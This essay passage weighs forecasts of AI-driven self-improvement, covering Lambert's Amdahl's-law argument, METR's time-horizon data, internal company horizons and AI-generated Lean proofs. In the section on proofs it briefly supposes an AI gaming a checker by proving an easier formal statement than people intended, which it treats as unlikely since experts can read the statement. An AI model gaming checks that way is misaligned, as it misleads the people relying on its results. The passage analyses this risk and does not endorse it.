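Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, takes a position between these forecasts. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he agrees that models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because more of the effort is wasted as companies add agents and computing power.

Much of the waste comes from coordination. One researcher can direct three or four agents profitably, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. The agents also tend to try similar things because they are copies of similar models. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design for how much parallel work can speed up a task:

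speed-up = 1 ÷ (share that can't be divided + share that can ÷ number of workers)

If a tenth of a research project depends on one person's judgement, ten agents make it about 5 times faster and 100 make it about 9 times faster. Even with 10,000 agents, the speed-up is just under 10 times. The only way past that limit is to shrink the tenth by giving the agents some of the judgement.

Lambert doubts that this will happen soon. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. Lambert also thinks models' writing has stopped improving much because people's tastes conflict. These are an experienced practitioner's impressions, offered without measurements. Office politics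 also slows research somewhat, since people still decide which projects get computing power.

Whether progress is "linear" depends partly on the scale. A steady gain of 14 points a year on Epoch's index is a straight line, but the length of tasks that models can handle then grows exponentially, increasing several-fold each year. A lasting doubling of the pace on Anthropic's index would be harder to reconcile with Lambert's forecast, because the line on that scale would bend upwards.

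In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and may automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

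Reed thinks that models become capable through contact with the economy. Kapoor and colleagues think instead that even a very capable model would change a hospital only as fast as the hospital could change its procedures.

### Long tasks and weak judgement

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set used to measure time horizon, the length of task that a model can handle at a given reliability. That length had been doubling about every four months, an eightfold increase each year. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

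In one of the judgement tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of the results useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

AI's weakness at designing evaluations is particularly important for a self-improvement loop, because a loop that outgrows its tests needs new ones, and people must write them if AI can't. This supports Reed's claim that automated researchers would have trouble recognising success. But the weakness doesn't look permanent. METR rated the newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff, since none of the evaluations the models designed reached that level.

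The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks can also grow while AI improves at both. If the length of the verifiable tasks it can complete grows eightfold in a year and the length of the open-ended ones doubles, the ratio between them quadruples. People who stress the gap and people who stress the progress could both be right about that year.

The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check that.

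Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are well past that easier range, so the finding affects estimates of past progress more than estimates of the current pace.

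Results inside AI companies are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes uneven results from coding agents in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The inference failures don't fit neatly with the division into verifiable and open-ended work, since inference code should be fairly easy to test.

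*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with the forecasts. For the best models on 1 September, a projection from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast is also more than 100 times too high for both companies, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

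The internal figures may understate what the models can do. If a quarter of the tasks employees assign are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no model could succeed 80% of the time, however short the tasks. Employees probably also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, hasn't published comparable data, so its models could be further ahead. Even so, a hundredfold gap is too large to treat benchmark horizons as the length of ordinary research work that AI can do reliably.

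Even within software, models do much better on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's earlier set. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. Reed could cite this as proof that models excel where they can practise against a checker. But the author now expects faster progress overall, because easily checked programming is useful for AI research.

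### Proofs and transfer

Mathematics is the clearest case of real gain in a field where AI can practise without the outside world. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a task. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes the proof and its version in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that this result also came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

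Cheating can't easily explain these results. Nobody knew the answers, so they couldn't have leaked into the training data, and a persuasive style has no effect on a proof checker. The proxy, passing the checker, is nearly the same as the true objective, proving the intended result. An AI could still exploit a badly written formal statement by proving something easier than people intended, but experts can read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

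The results also count against the idea that practice with a checker only produces variations on existing methods. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Lambert had doubted that models were close to making such discoveries, at least in AI research.

They don't refute Reed, who makes an exception for work that consists of text. A mathematical proof is such work, and a data centre can check it. Evidence against Reed would show that training on mathematics and code also makes a model better at work that is harder to check.

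There is only a little evidence that training on code and maths improves open-ended work. R-Zero's training on maths problems also raised its scores on general reasoning tests, but those tests have checkable answers too. METR's higher ratings for evaluation design could reflect transfer from code and maths, or companies could have trained their models directly on that kind of judgement. A proper experiment would give one of two copies of a model extra training on code and maths, then have experts judge open-ended work from both without knowing which copy produced it.

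### What each forecast predicts

METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't show whether Reed or Cotra is right, because both expect automated research to raise the capability index quickly. They disagree about how well models would do on their first day in a job that left few records for training. Reed predicts that they would do badly and improve roughly as fast as they gained experience. Cotra and *AI 2027* predict that models would soon beat the best experts, even in fields where they had received little training.

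Competition between companies could test Reed's view. Suppose one company automates its research almost completely but has few customers in logistics, while a rival does research more slowly but receives records from thousands of logistics firms. If Reed is right, the rival should have the better logistics model. If research speed matters most, the first company should soon overtake it.

Lambert and Cotra make different forecasts about the pace of AI research itself. If Lambert is right, the pace should level off even as companies add many more agents, and the remaining delays should come from human judgement and access to computers. Cotra's extrapolation requires the pace to keep rising. Kapoor and colleagues could be right about society in either case, since they expect AI's effects to lag behind its abilities wherever organisations are slow to change.

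Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027, so some of this should become clear fairly soon. If that happens, and AI still can't replace most lawyers or managers a year or two later despite much higher test scores, their view that automating AI research leads to AI that can do other jobs will look doubtful. If models become excellent at such jobs after only a few weeks of real use, Reed will have been right that they needed practice on the job but wrong about how long it would take.
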